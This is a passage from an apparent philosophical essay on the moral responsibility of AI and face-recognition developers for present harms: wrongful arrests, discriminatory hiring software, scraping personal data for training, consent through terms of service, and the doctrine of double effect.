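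The hypothetical firm knows that its sales will put some innocent people in jail. Brewers also know that some of their customers will drive drunk, and few people think that brewers violate the rights of those whom drunk drivers kill. But the two cases differ in two ways. Drunk drivers misuse the brewer's product, whereas a wrongful arrest can begin with an officer using face recognition to find a suspect, which is what police buy it for. A brewer can also do little about drunk driving without giving up selling beer, but the firm could pay examiners to check its results.

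### Enabling and complicity

Someone *causes* a harm, in Hart and Honoré's sense, when it results from their act without another person's informed choice in between. They *enable* it when they supply the means and someone else chooses to do the harm. They are *complicit* when they contribute to another person's wrong and share the blame for it. Enabling is often innocent, since even the company that made the sergeant's email program also enabled Dillon's arrest.

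Philosophers disagree about when a contributor becomes complicit. In *Complicity*, Christopher Kutz emphasises the intention to take part in something with others. The face recognition firm intends to help police find suspects but not to help them jail the innocent, so whether it is complicit depends on how one describes what the firm and the police are doing together. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin give more weight to how bad the wrong is, how much the contribution matters and what the contributor knew. By these tests, the firm has a weak defence, because wrongful jailing is serious, the firm knows that it happens, and a man like Dillon would never have been a suspect without the search.

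Two US Supreme Court cases show how much marketing can matter in deciding whether a seller is part of a buyer's crime. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the court cleared suppliers of sugar, yeast and cans whose goods had ended up with illegal distillers. Knowing that a buyer would break the law did not by itself make a seller part of a conspiracy. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the court upheld the conviction of a mail-order company that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed. The company had encouraged large orders with discounts and continued after federal officials warned it.

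The company in the second case made money from the illegal sales themselves. The software firm gains nothing from a wrong match, so it looks more like the sugar suppliers. But it would be making money from the carelessness that sends people to jail if its sales staff told police that the software could identify suspects on its own, or if departments bought it because it let them skip ordinary detective work.

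Whether the firm commits a wrong or is only complicit in it also affects whether lowering catastrophic risk can justify its conduct. Suppose a threshold deontologist holds that someone may wrongfully jail a person only if this saves at least 1,000 lives, but may be complicit in the jailing if it saves at least 500. If the firm's work were expected to save 800 lives per wrongful jailing, the firm would have to stop if it counted as doing the jailing itself, but could continue if it were only complicit. An absolutist about jailing innocent people would also have to decide whether the prohibition covers helping someone else do it.

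### Hiring software and *Mobley v. Workday*

Hiring software can leave even less of the decision to another person. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday, and none hired him. One rejection came in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination by race, age and disability.

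Workday replied that its customers control their own hiring. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let much of the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Rejecting applicants is traditionally an employer's job, and Mobley alleged that employers had delegated some of it to Workday. Lin distinguished this alleged role from that of software that mechanically applies an employer's chosen criteria. In May 2025, she allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join an age discrimination claim. Workday had told the court that its customers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period in question. Lin did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

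This theory avoids much of the argument about officers. If software rejects an applicant before anyone has read the application, nobody makes an informed choice between the software's decision and the harm. The employer is still responsible for delegating the decision, but that doesn't excuse the company that carried it out. A face recognition firm is further from the harm, since somebody still has to apply for a warrant and make the arrest. It would be closer if officers routinely treated the top result as a positive identification.

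Discrimination can wrong an applicant who would not have got the job anyway. Deborah Hellman, in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?*, argues that it is wrong when it demeans people, treating them as having lower moral worth. Sophia Moreau, in *Faces of Inequality*, adds that it can deny people the freedom to make choices without their race or age counting against them. Neither account requires a programmer to dislike anyone. Even without proving which job he lost, Mobley can complain that he never had the same chance as other applicants.

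Bias in an algorithm is also harder for its maker to blame on the user. An officer can check an alibi, and a recruiter can read a rejected application, but neither can see from a single result that the software makes more mistakes about one group. The maker can measure this before selling the product. If it finds a large gap or doesn't check for one, and sells the product without telling buyers, it has wronged the people who bear the extra errors, even if the buyer wrongs them too.

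### What would show that makers share in the wrong

Lawsuits could uncover some of the missing facts. Amazon's records might show whether it knew that St. Louis police were using Rekognition and whether it could have ended their access. Sales presentations and emails would show whether makers promised police identifications or only leads. A company that kept the same default settings after learning of several false arrests would have a much weaker defence than one that had never heard of any.

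To test how much the design matters, researchers could give officers the same evidence and the same wrong candidate, show only some of them a score of 93%, and compare how many in each group would apply for a warrant. If hiding the score prevented many of the mistakes, makers who display it would share responsibility for them. If officers made the same mistakes with every design and ignored every warning, the police would bear most of the blame, but a maker that knew this would still have to justify selling to them.

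We already know the most important facts about the hypothetical firm, including that trained examiners could prevent eight of the ten arrests. That figure may be optimistic, since the ACLU cites average error rates of about 30% for professional examiners in simulated face recognition tasks. Even so, the firm shares responsibility with the police for every arrest that it could prevent at a modest cost but doesn't. It's harder to judge whether the firm is also responsible for the arrests that even careful checking would miss. That depends on how far a seller must answer for mistakes that it can predict but only its customers can prevent, and more evidence about the software won't settle that question.

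## Does collecting personal data for training infringe a moral right to privacy?

A face recognition firm can defend itself by saying that a police officer made the arrest, but a laboratory that copies people's posts to train a model can't shift responsibility in this way, because it does the copying itself or pays someone to do it. It is less clear whether the copying wrongs anyone, since most of the people whose words end up in a training set never find out, and the laboratory's staff will probably never read what they wrote.

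### What developers collect

Developers get most of their training text by *web scraping*, in which software downloads public pages, follows the links on them and stores what it finds. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a body of European privacy regulators, warns in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that developers whose software follows every link may have little idea whose data they hold. Some chatbot companies also train on users' conversations unless users opt out.

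Developers train image models on photographs, including family pictures. In 2024 Human Rights Watch found links to 170 photographs of Brazilian children in LAION-5B, a dataset of links to nearly six billion images that developers had used to train image generators. The group had checked less than 0.0001% of the dataset.

Suppose a teacher posts under a nickname on a public forum for people with epilepsy. She describes a seizure, says she hasn't told her school, and mentions her town and the subject she teaches. Ten years later, an AI lab's software copies the post along with billions of other pages.

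### What can go wrong

The model might repeat the teacher's post, because language models can reproduce some of their training text word for word, which researchers call *memorisation*. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the opening words of books and asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost verbatim, and Grok 3 produced 70.3%, without any attempt to bypass their safeguards. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% or less. Models memorise text more readily when it appears many times in the training data, as passages from a famous novel do, but her post may appear only once.

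Personal details can still leak. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got ChatGPT to output training data, and about 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information. The same year, Carlini and others recovered about a hundred near-copies of training images from the image generator Stable Diffusion, including photographs of real people. As *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out, a capable model in such tests can copy text that is already in the prompt, so researchers should check how well it reproduces similar text that it never saw in training.

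A model can also work out things that people never disclosed. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues asked GPT-4 to guess attributes of Reddit users, such as location, income and sex, from their comments. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one of their examples, a complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, reveals the writer's city.

Enough of these clues can identify someone. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, using 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent with web search to identify each person. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%), and about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4. The researchers warn that these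 people were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous users.

The agent worked from the open web and from summaries of posts that the researchers supplied, so leaving the teacher's post out of the training set would do little to stop a suspicious head teacher from pasting it into a chatbot and asking who wrote it. The teacher's complaint would then be against the head teacher, and perhaps against the company that sold such a capable tool. Leaving the post out would, however, prevent the model from memorising it.

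### Four accounts of the right, applied to one post

In "The Right to Privacy" (1975), Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that the right to privacy is a cluster of other rights, mainly rights over one's body and property. For example, if someone uses an X-ray device to look at a picture that a man keeps in a safe, they infringe a right he has as the picture's owner. In her view, people have rights only against certain ways of finding out facts about them and certain uses of those facts, and no one has a right that a fact about them stay unknown.

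The teacher put her post where anyone could read it, so the laboratory didn't use a forbidden method to get it. Adjusting a model's parameters also hardly uses the fact that she has epilepsy. She might have a copyright complaint, but that would be about her words rather than her illness. If the model's output later revealed her epilepsy to her employer, Thomson could object to that use of the fact.

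Other philosophers and lawyers understand privacy as control over information. In *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), Alan Westin defined it as people's claim to decide when, how and to what extent others learn about them. On this account, the laboratory infringes the teacher's right as soon as it copies the post, even if nobody reads it, because she chose to share it with a forum and not an AI company. She also loses the power to change her mind. She can delete the post from the forum, but the EDPB notes that developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model.

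Thomson objected to this account with the example of a neighbour who invents a device that sees through walls. Everyone on the street loses control over who can see them at home, but he infringes nobody's privacy until he points it at a house. A model that could repeat the teacher's post but never does is like the unused device. Control also seems too broad a test. A forum member who mentions the post to her husband takes it out of the teacher's control, but few people would say she infringed a right.

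Andrei Marmor, in "What Is the Right to Privacy?" (2015), defends a narrower view, on which people need reasonable control over how they present themselves, so that they can show one side to colleagues and another to friends. Someone infringes the right by changing other people's surroundings so that those people can no longer control what they reveal. On this view, copying the post doesn't by itself infringe the teacher's right, because it reveals nothing about her to anyone, but naming her to her employer would.

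A cheap tool that could identify almost anyone would be a harder case for Marmor. People who write under pseudonyms would no longer know how much they were revealing, even if nobody had looked them up. The EDPB similarly worries that people who feel watched will censor themselves. Marmor could therefore object to selling such a tool before it had exposed anyone, but he would be objecting to what it can do, not to the copying of personal data for training.

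Helen Nissenbaum defines privacy as information moving according to the norms of the setting where people shared it. These norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. On the forum, patients tell other patients about their illness so that they can support each other. The laboratory is a new recipient with a new purpose, so its copying breaks those norms even if no person reads the posts.

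In *Privacy in Context* (2010), Nissenbaum treats this as a presumption against the new practice, which can still be acceptable if it serves the relevant values better than the old one did. If the model gave people with epilepsy good advice, for example, that would count in the laboratory's favour. Nissenbaum judges those values by asking what the setting is for, so on this view a developer can't justify scraping just by saying that it is now so common that everybody expects it. If common practice were enough to set the norm, companies could make any scraping acceptable by doing more of it.

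| Account | The laboratory copies the post and no human reads it | The model reveals the post or its author |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson | No infringement of privacy | Infringement, if she has a right against this use |
| Control | Infringement | Further infringement |
| Marmor | No infringement | Infringement |
| Nissenbaum | Infringement, unless the new practice serves the setting's values better | Infringement, with the same exception |

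Kevin Macnish thinks privacy is lost only when someone accesses the information. He imagines leaving a diary in a café and coming back to find a stranger holding it, unopened. The owner feels relieved, which suggests that it matters whether anyone has read the diary. But if the stranger had photocopied every page without reading any, the owner would have good reason to be angry. So copying without reading can infringe a claim, though a much weaker one than the claim against being read. The claim is weaker still if the writer has already made the material public.

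### Public posts and the reply from aggregation

Some people would say the teacher has no claim, because she published the information herself. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog reply in "The Great Scrape" (2025) that public information isn't open to every use. Scattered facts about a person have some protection because they take effort to find and combine, and scraping removes that protection. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1989, when it let the FBI withhold a man's criminal record from journalists, even though entries in such records are often public in local courthouses. Solove and Hartzog argue that scraping breaks most of the principles behind privacy law, such as telling people what happens to their data, and that it should have to serve the public interest.

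The deanonymisation experiment supports them. Lermen and colleagues found that an agent could do in minutes what might take a human investigator hours, using clues the investigator would also recognise. The information was already public, but putting it together used to take much more work.

The argument from aggregation applies better to a file on one person than to a language model. The FBI had collected records of the man's arrests under his name. Training uses the teacher's post to make tiny adjustments to billions of numbers, and nobody can look her up in the resulting model unless it has memorised something about her. The argument is strongest against a developer that builds a database for finding people.

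### Clearview AI

Clearview AI's face search engine is such a database. According to the National Law Review, the company has scraped more than 60 billion facial images from social media, news sites and other public pages. Its software measures each face, and a customer who uploads a photograph of a stranger gets back other pictures of the same person with links to where they appeared. A search can reveal someone's relationships, politics and religion as well as their name, as Hamilton (2026) noted for a US appeals court in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*. The software exposes people this way when it works correctly, so they have a complaint even if the police never arrest anyone by mistake.

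The case is hard because the photographs were public and, as a lower court noted, Clearview's tool had helped solve crimes and clear people who were wrongly accused. But the tool also takes away a protester's choice of which strangers learn her name, which is the kind of loss that concerns Marmor. Nissenbaum could object that people posted their wedding pictures for friends, not for police searches. Even Thomson might compare measuring faces to using the X-ray device, since nobody can learn a passer-by's name just by looking at her.

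Some of Clearview's customers were private. Vestrand (2022), in *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, alleged that Clearview had sold access to more than 200 private companies and that the department store Macy's had run over 6,000 searches. In a 2022 settlement with the ACLU, Clearview agreed to a permanent ban on giving private parties access except in compliance with Illinois's biometric privacy law.

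A separate class action covered everyone in the United States whose biometric data was in the database. Clearview couldn't afford a large payment, so it agreed to give the class the equivalent of a 23% stake in the company, worth about $51.75 million. Two class members objected that their compensation would depend on Clearview continuing the invasion of privacy they were suing over. A judge approved the settlement in March 2025, but the appeals court threw out the approval in July 2026. Illinois residents were to get ten shares each and people in most other states one, and the court objected that nobody had represented the one-share group separately. It found nothing inherently wrong with the stake, or with letting the scraping continue, partly because the remaining privacy claims were weak or untested.

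Regulators in other countries have been much harsher. In 2021, Canada's privacy commissioners called Clearview's practice mass surveillance and rejected its defence that the photographs were public. The same year, Australia's regulator ordered Clearview to stop collecting Australians' images and delete those it had. France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have together fined the company more than €90 million.

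Britain fined Clearview more than £7.5 million in 2022, but a tribunal ruled the next year that the regulator had no jurisdiction. A higher tribunal partly reversed that ruling in October 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge a year later (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview denies that its technology monitors behaviour and argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří*, describes the affair as a test of European enforcement that is going badly.

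### General models and the legitimate-interest test

European law is more permissive toward general models. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a developer needs a legal basis for using personal data. Consent rarely works for scraping, because the developer can't ask everyone, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) does not accept that people consent to scraping by posting in public. Companies therefore usually rely on *legitimate interest*, which has three conditions.

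1. The developer has an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative.
2. It needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and no less intrusive method would work as well.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not override the developer's interest.

A laboratory might satisfy the first condition more easily by citing its interest in developing a chatbot than its interest in preventing human extinction. The EDPB accepts that developing a chatbot may be a legitimate interest, but a regulator could call a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction speculative.

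The third condition depends partly on what people can reasonably expect. The EDPB thinks users can expect developers to use their data if a freely accessible platform allows scraping and warns them about it, but not if the platform blocks scrapers and forbids AI training. A developer would generally pass if it trained a text model only on material that people had clearly made public, limited what the model memorised and helped people exercise their rights. A company that collected voice recordings for a voice generator without any safeguards would fail.

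The teacher has extra protection because her post is about her health. The GDPR prohibits using health data unless a special exception applies, and the EDPB wants developers to avoid sites that are bound to contain it, which would probably rule out an epilepsy forum. If her post got through the filters, the developer would have to delete it from the dataset after finding it.

The guidelines were still a draft when the EDPB's consultation closed on 30 October 2026, but courts had already begun to apply the test. In May 2025, a Cologne court refused in a fast-track ruling to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts.

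EU governments also want to change the law. In April 2026 they opposed a special GDPR article on AI training, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but on 21 October they accepted a version of it. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Daten-Omnibus* that developers would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, who would keep their right to object. In *AI* (2026), a statement on the vote by the privacy group noyb, Max Schrems calls the change "digital expropriation" and expects the weighing to favour companies' profits almost automatically. If noyb is right, the teacher would in practice have to show why her interests should prevail, whereas now the developer has to justify itself. The proposal isn't law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, before negotiating with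 the governments.

### How serious is it beside a wrongful arrest?

The laboratory in the earlier example copies the posts of 100 million people and saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If it takes saving 1,000 lives to justify jailing one innocent person, saving 8,000 could justify a wrong as serious as jailing eight. The laboratory may go ahead only if all the copying together is no worse than that, so jailing one innocent person must be at least 12.5 million times as bad as copying one person's posts.

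Legal figures can support either view. Illinois law sets damages of $1,000 for negligently misusing someone's biometric data. For 100 million people, that comes to $100 billion, or 10,000 times what Angela Lipps is claiming for her months in jail. But if 100 million people had shared the Clearview settlement equally, each would have received about 52 cents before legal fees, and the whole settlement is only about five times her claim. Neither figure is a good measure of moral seriousness, because legislators set damages partly to deter companies, and the settlement reflected what Clearview could afford. Both figures also concern faces, which are harder to change than a nickname.

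Comparing people one at a time favours the laboratory more. If the teacher's post only sits in a training set, she loses very little. In return, if the laboratory's estimate is right, her own risk of dying in a catastrophe falls by one in a million. The man in jail could reasonably refuse that exchange, but many people in her position would accept it. She can still complain that nobody asked her, but if complaints like hers don't add up across people, a fairly small safety gain could outweigh even 100 million of them.

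The comparison changes if the model reveals her epilepsy and she loses her job, which could hurt her as much as a night in jail. If that happened to one person in ten million, the laboratory would have ten victims, as many as the face recognition firm puts in jail, and it would need about as large a safety gain as the firm to justify harming them. Nobody has measured how often such exposures happen. Developers can make them rarer by leaving out health forums, removing duplicate text and blocking personal details in a model's answers. A laboratory that skips these precautions to save money for safety research is making the same choice as the firm that won't pay for examiners.

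## Terms of service and people who never agreed

If the teacher had told the laboratory that it could train on her post, she could hardly complain when it did. A patient's consent makes a surgeon's cut treatment rather than assault. By agreeing, she waives her right not to be cut, so the surgeon has no infringement to justify. Even an absolutist can accept this, because the constraint exists to protect the patient and she may lift it. A developer with valid consent from everyone it affects would need no safety gain to justify its conduct.

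Consent has this effect only under certain conditions. The patient has to know roughly what the surgeon will do and what could go wrong. She needs a real alternative, which someone handing over a wallet at gunpoint doesn't have. Her consent covers only what she agreed to, so permission to remove her appendix doesn't extend to a kidney. And she must be able to withdraw it, at least while the surgeon can still safely stop. The GDPR sets much the same conditions for consent to the use of personal data, and also requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it.

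### A chatbot's training setting

In August 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on people's conversations with Claude. Existing users saw a notice with a large "Accept" button and a smaller switch, already on, that allowed training. If they left the switch on, Anthropic could keep their new chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. Anthropic told users the data would improve Claude's coding and reasoning and the company's systems for detecting harmful content.

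Users had a real alternative, since they could turn the switch off and go on using Claude. But permission to train future models is much less specific, because it covers models that nobody has designed yet. Someone happy to improve a coding assistant might object to improving a military one. Users who withdraw consent by turning the switch off keep their later chats out of training, but existing models stay as they are.

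It is harder to say whether users were informed. The notice was short and described the change, but when a switch is on by default, people who never notice it count as agreeing, and there are probably many of them. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that made them give up their first child as payment.

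### Can people agree to terms they haven't read?

In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn argued that someone who signs a standard form specifically agrees to the few terms the parties discussed and to the general type of deal. He thought the signer also gives blanket assent to the form's other terms, as long as they aren't unreasonable and don't undermine the main bargain.

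There is a good defence of thin consent, meaning agreement by people who know only the outline of what they are accepting. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that reading the privacy policy of every website an American visited would take about 200 hours a year. Most people have better uses for that time. They get a useful service, expect the company to do something with their data, and accept some risk that it will turn out badly, just as patients take medicines without studying the trials. It would be rather condescending to tell users that their agreement is worthless because they didn't read the policies.

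Daniel Solove objects that reading the terms of service wouldn't help much. In "Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma" (2013), he argues that people deal with too many companies to manage their privacy with each one, and that the harm often comes from combining data later, which nobody can assess when they agree to the terms. Someone who posted a holiday photograph in 2012 could have read every word of the site's terms without learning that Clearview would use the photograph to help police identify her.

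In "Murky Consent" (2024), Solove proposes keeping this kind of consent but having the law treat most of it as a weak and conditional permission. Companies would still have duties not to betray users' expectations or expose them to unreasonable risks. This is close to Llewellyn's limit. Under either, a chatbot company could train on an ordinary conversation about recipes but couldn't publish someone's medical questions because of a sentence on page 30 of its terms. Someone would still have to decide which uses are reasonable, since a user's click doesn't settle that.

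### People who never saw the terms

Suppose a man pastes his sister's messages about her divorce into a chatbot and asks how to reply. He has left on the setting that lets the developer train on his chats. He can give up his own claims over the conversation, but not hers, and she doesn't know it exists. Perhaps he does her no wrong by seeking advice, since people often discuss their relatives with friends without asking. But unlike a friend, the developer keeps a copy for five years and uses it to build a product.

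Job applicants at least deal with the company that screens them, and some see a consent form. Illinois requires employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. But employers don't have to offer another kind of interview, so an applicant who refuses may lose the chance of the job. The 1.1 billion rejections in Workday's case suggest that most large employers might use similar software. If they do, applicants can't easily avoid it by applying elsewhere.

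The people in a police database have even less choice. Florida's FACES system includes driver's licence photographs, and few adults in Florida can manage without a car. The police could answer that they don't rely on consent because their authority comes from law. But that authority only covers arrests on good grounds, so a company that sells software to the police can't use it to excuse arrests they had no right to make.

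### The visitor at the door

Ring, which Amazon owns, makes doorbells with cameras. In December 2025 it launched Familiar Faces, a feature that measures the faces of people who approach the door and compares them with stored measurements. The doorbell's owner can attach a name to a face, so that alerts read "Chris at Front Door" instead of "Person at Front Door". The feature is off by default, but visitors can't turn it off once the owner has turned it on.

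Charles Sigwalt, a Virginia man whose friends and relatives have Ring cameras, sued Amazon and Ring in federal court in Seattle on 1 June 2026. In his complaint, *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026), he alleges that Ring's facial recognition feature collected his face data without his knowledge or consent, and he seeks to represent everyone in the United States to whom this happened. His claims include intrusion upon seclusion, negligence and violations of Virginia's consumer protection and computer crime laws, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature*.

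In written answers posted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Ring (2025) was asked whether it would seek consent from anyone besides camera owners. It pointed to a message in its app reminding customers to obey laws that may require consent. This leaves owners to ask for consent themselves. An owner can ask her babysitter, but as SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026) points out, she can't ask a courier who has not arrived yet. Getting face data deleted is no easier. Senator Ed Markey's office concluded from Amazon's answers to him that people must ask each camera owner separately. For Amazon's own drivers, who typically make at least 150 stops a day, that could mean contacting a large number of owners.

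Ring does not offer the feature in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, because of their biometric privacy laws. Sigwalt's lawyers treat this as proof that the company could comply everywhere and chose not to. But it may equally show that the only way to comply is to leave the feature out, because nobody knows how to get consent from every passer-by.

Ring's face recognition puts a measurement of every stranger's face on the company's servers, where Ring says it can keep an unnamed profile for 30 to 180 days after the last sighting, depending on the owner's settings. Ring's best moral defence is that householders have always recognised their visitors without asking permission, and this infringes nobody's rights, though a neighbour who remembers a face doesn't create a company record of it. If Ring's practice is a wrong, it is far smaller than a wrongful arrest, but no safety gain offsets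 it, since Ring says it doesn't use the face data to train models.

The plaintiffs have filed an amended complaint in the case, which Hagens Berman, a law firm on their side, now lists as *Ortega v. Amazon*. In September, Amazon and Ring asked the judge to dismiss it. Their two main arguments are that the plaintiffs haven't shown that the feature processed the plaintiffs' faces, and that they can't use general state laws to create biometric claims that legislators never authorised (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*). By early November no court had found the companies liable or certified a class, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected.

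The first argument shows how hard it is for a bystander to complain. Plaintiffs in a similar case against Google over its Nest cameras say the way Google built the system keeps them from identifying which devices scanned them. If they are right, bystanders who didn't know enough to consent also lack the information they need to sue. The second argument may well succeed in court, but it concerns what the law allows, not whether anyone agreed.

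Amazon has faced this kind of claim before, in a suit under Illinois law. It argued that the people its doorbells filmed "have no relationship whatsoever with Ring", as MediaPost's *Amazon Must Face Biometric Privacy Claims Over Ring Doorbells* reports. Amazon meant that it couldn't identify them, and a judge let the case go ahead in 2022 because he couldn't yet tell whether that was true. But if passers-by have no relationship with Ring, they can't have accepted its terms. This sometimes leaves them better off than customers. In another case, a court paused Ring camera buyers' claims while they went to arbitration, as the plaintiffs acknowledge in *In Re Ring Privacy Litigation second amended consolidated complaint* (2020).

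### Would everyone have agreed in advance?

A developer can't ask every passer-by for consent, so it might appeal to *hypothetical consent*, the agreement people would have given if asked. Doctors rely on it when they treat an unconscious patient. The face recognition firm also relied on it when it offered in January to lower each resident's risk of death by 33 times as much as it raised their risk of jail.

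Suppose each of the ten wrongful arrests leads to five and a half months in jail, as Angela Lipps's did. For someone with 46 years left to live, that is about a hundredth of her remaining life. If she therefore considers the jailing a hundredth as bad as dying, she should accept the offer whenever it cuts her risk of death by more than a hundredth of the risk of jail it adds. If the ten arrests are spread evenly over 330 million people, the cut is about 3,300 times as large as it needs to be.

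But face recognition can only pick out people whose photographs are in the database. If the firm's customers search custody photographs of 30,000 people, those people bear the whole risk.

| | Everyone, if the risk is spread evenly | The 30,000 in the database | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added risk of jail, per million | 0.03 | 333 | 0 |
| Equivalent risk of death, per million | 0.0003 | 3.3 | 0 |
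| Cut in risk of death, per million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Would they accept? | Yes | No | Yes |

The number of arrests and the average risk are the same in both cases, but 30,000 people now have good reason to refuse. With these figures, the bargain is bad for the people at risk whenever there are fewer than 100,000 of them. If the police enlarged the database by adding everyone's licence photograph, each person's risk would fall enough to give them all reason to accept, but this would not prevent any arrests.

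The economist John Harsanyi suggested keeping the agreement unanimous by asking what people would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Without knowing whether they were in the database, they would all accept. Ronald Dworkin's reply to John Rawls, who used a similar device, also works here. Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, when he didn't know its value. If he learns on Tuesday that it is a masterpiece, nobody can make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. The people in the database know they are in it. What they would have chosen without knowing this may help show whether a policy is fair, but they haven't agreed to it.

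The firm could also make a better offer. US regulators value small reductions in the risk of death at about $13 million per life saved. At that rate, the bargain leaves each of the 30,000 people about $30 a year worse off, so the firm could make up the difference for less than $1 million a year. An executive who believes in the bargain and takes these people's consent seriously would offer them the money and see who accepts, rather than guess.

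### If every risk needed consent

A rule requiring actual consent to every risk would forbid almost everything, as would a ban on all risk. A bus driver puts every pedestrian on the route in slight danger, so under the consent rule any one of them could stop the service by objecting.

Consent therefore can't be the only thing that makes a risk permissible. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that exposing a person to a risk is permissible if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly qualifies, because most people endangered by traffic also travel by road. The firm's sales don't qualify if 30,000 people bear a risk of jail for everyone else's benefit and are worse off overall. On this view, those people can object to the sales without claiming a veto over every risk.

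People threatened by an AI catastrophe haven't consented to that risk either. In the poll published with the Pro-Human declaration, a majority of likely voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, which is close to a refusal. If other companies are creating the danger, the face recognition firm can fairly say that stopping its research would leave eight billion people more exposed to a risk they never accepted. That gives those people a complaint against the other companies, but the firm still doesn't have permission from the 30,000. A laboratory that builds the dangerous systems itself is in a weaker position, because it has to justify its actions both to the people whose data it took and to everyone its models might kill.

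## Are present harms a means to safety or a side effect?

A developer that harms people without their consent may still say that it never meant to harm them. The face recognition firm gains nothing when its software identifies the wrong man. According to the *doctrine of double effect*, harm that someone intends, as an end or a means, is harder to justify than equal harm they only foresee as a side effect. If the doctrine is right, a safety gain too small to justify jailing innocent people on purpose might still justify selling a product that leads to their arrest.

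### The doctrine and its conditions

Thomas Aquinas usually gets credit for the doctrine of double effect. He argued in the thirteenth century that a man may kill an attacker if he aims only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a modern version by Joseph Mangan, which permits an act with both a good and a bad effect if it meets four conditions.

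1. The act itself is good, or at least neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a serious enough reason to permit the bad effect.

The distinction is usually illustrated with two bomber pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians to frighten their government into surrendering. The tactical bomber destroys a weapons factory, knowing that the explosion will kill the same number of civilians nearby. Many people think that only the tactical bomber's raid could be permissible. That raid would succeed just as well if the neighbourhood were empty, whereas the terror bomber's would fail.

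Most of the doctrine's secular defenders claim only that using harm as a means needs a stronger justification than causing it as a side effect, not that it is always wrong. A threshold deontologist who agreed could set a higher threshold for harm used as a means. The 800 lives the firm expects to save per arrest might then justify the arrests if they were a side effect, but not if they were a means.

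### Quinn's revision

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber only needs the civilians to appear dead until the government surrenders. His plan would still work if they came back to life after the war. If people intend only what their plans strictly require, he doesn't intend the deaths, and the doctrine no longer separates him from the tactical bomber.

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, answered by looking at the victims' involvement instead of their deaths. In *harmful direct agency*, someone deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and that involvement harms them. In *harmful indirect agency*, he harms people without intending to involve them in this way, or the involvement he intends doesn't contribute to the harm. The terror bomber needs civilians under his bombs, so his agency is direct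 whether or not he needs them dead. Quinn thought harmful direct agency carries an extra insult, the presumption that the victim is "available for one's purposes".

Quinn also divided direct agency into two kinds (Muir 2001, *A Defence of the Doctrine of Double Effect*). It is *opportunistic* when the agent benefits from the victims' presence, as the terror bomber does, and *eliminative* when the agent removes victims who are in the way. Quinn thought the difference between direct and indirect harm was less pronounced in eliminative cases.

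### Arrests, rejections and experiments on the public

One way to apply Quinn's test is to ask whether the developer's plan would work as well without the victims. It would in the case of the ten wrongful arrests, because a face search would work perfectly if the culprit were the only person in the database. The innocent people in it only make mistakes possible. The arrests are therefore a side effect of the firm's sales, but not of the officer's actions, because he means to jail this particular man, wrongly believing that he is guilty.

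Biased hiring software is less clear-cut. Suppose a company's software wrongly rejects older applicants more often than younger ones. Employers buy the software to get through applications faster, and most would presumably pay as much for it without the bias. So the company's revenue, and any safety research it funds, doesn't depend on the discrimination. But employers do intend the software to reject people. An older applicant could describe this as eliminative agency, because employers use the software to remove him from the pile, even though nobody intended to remove him for his age.

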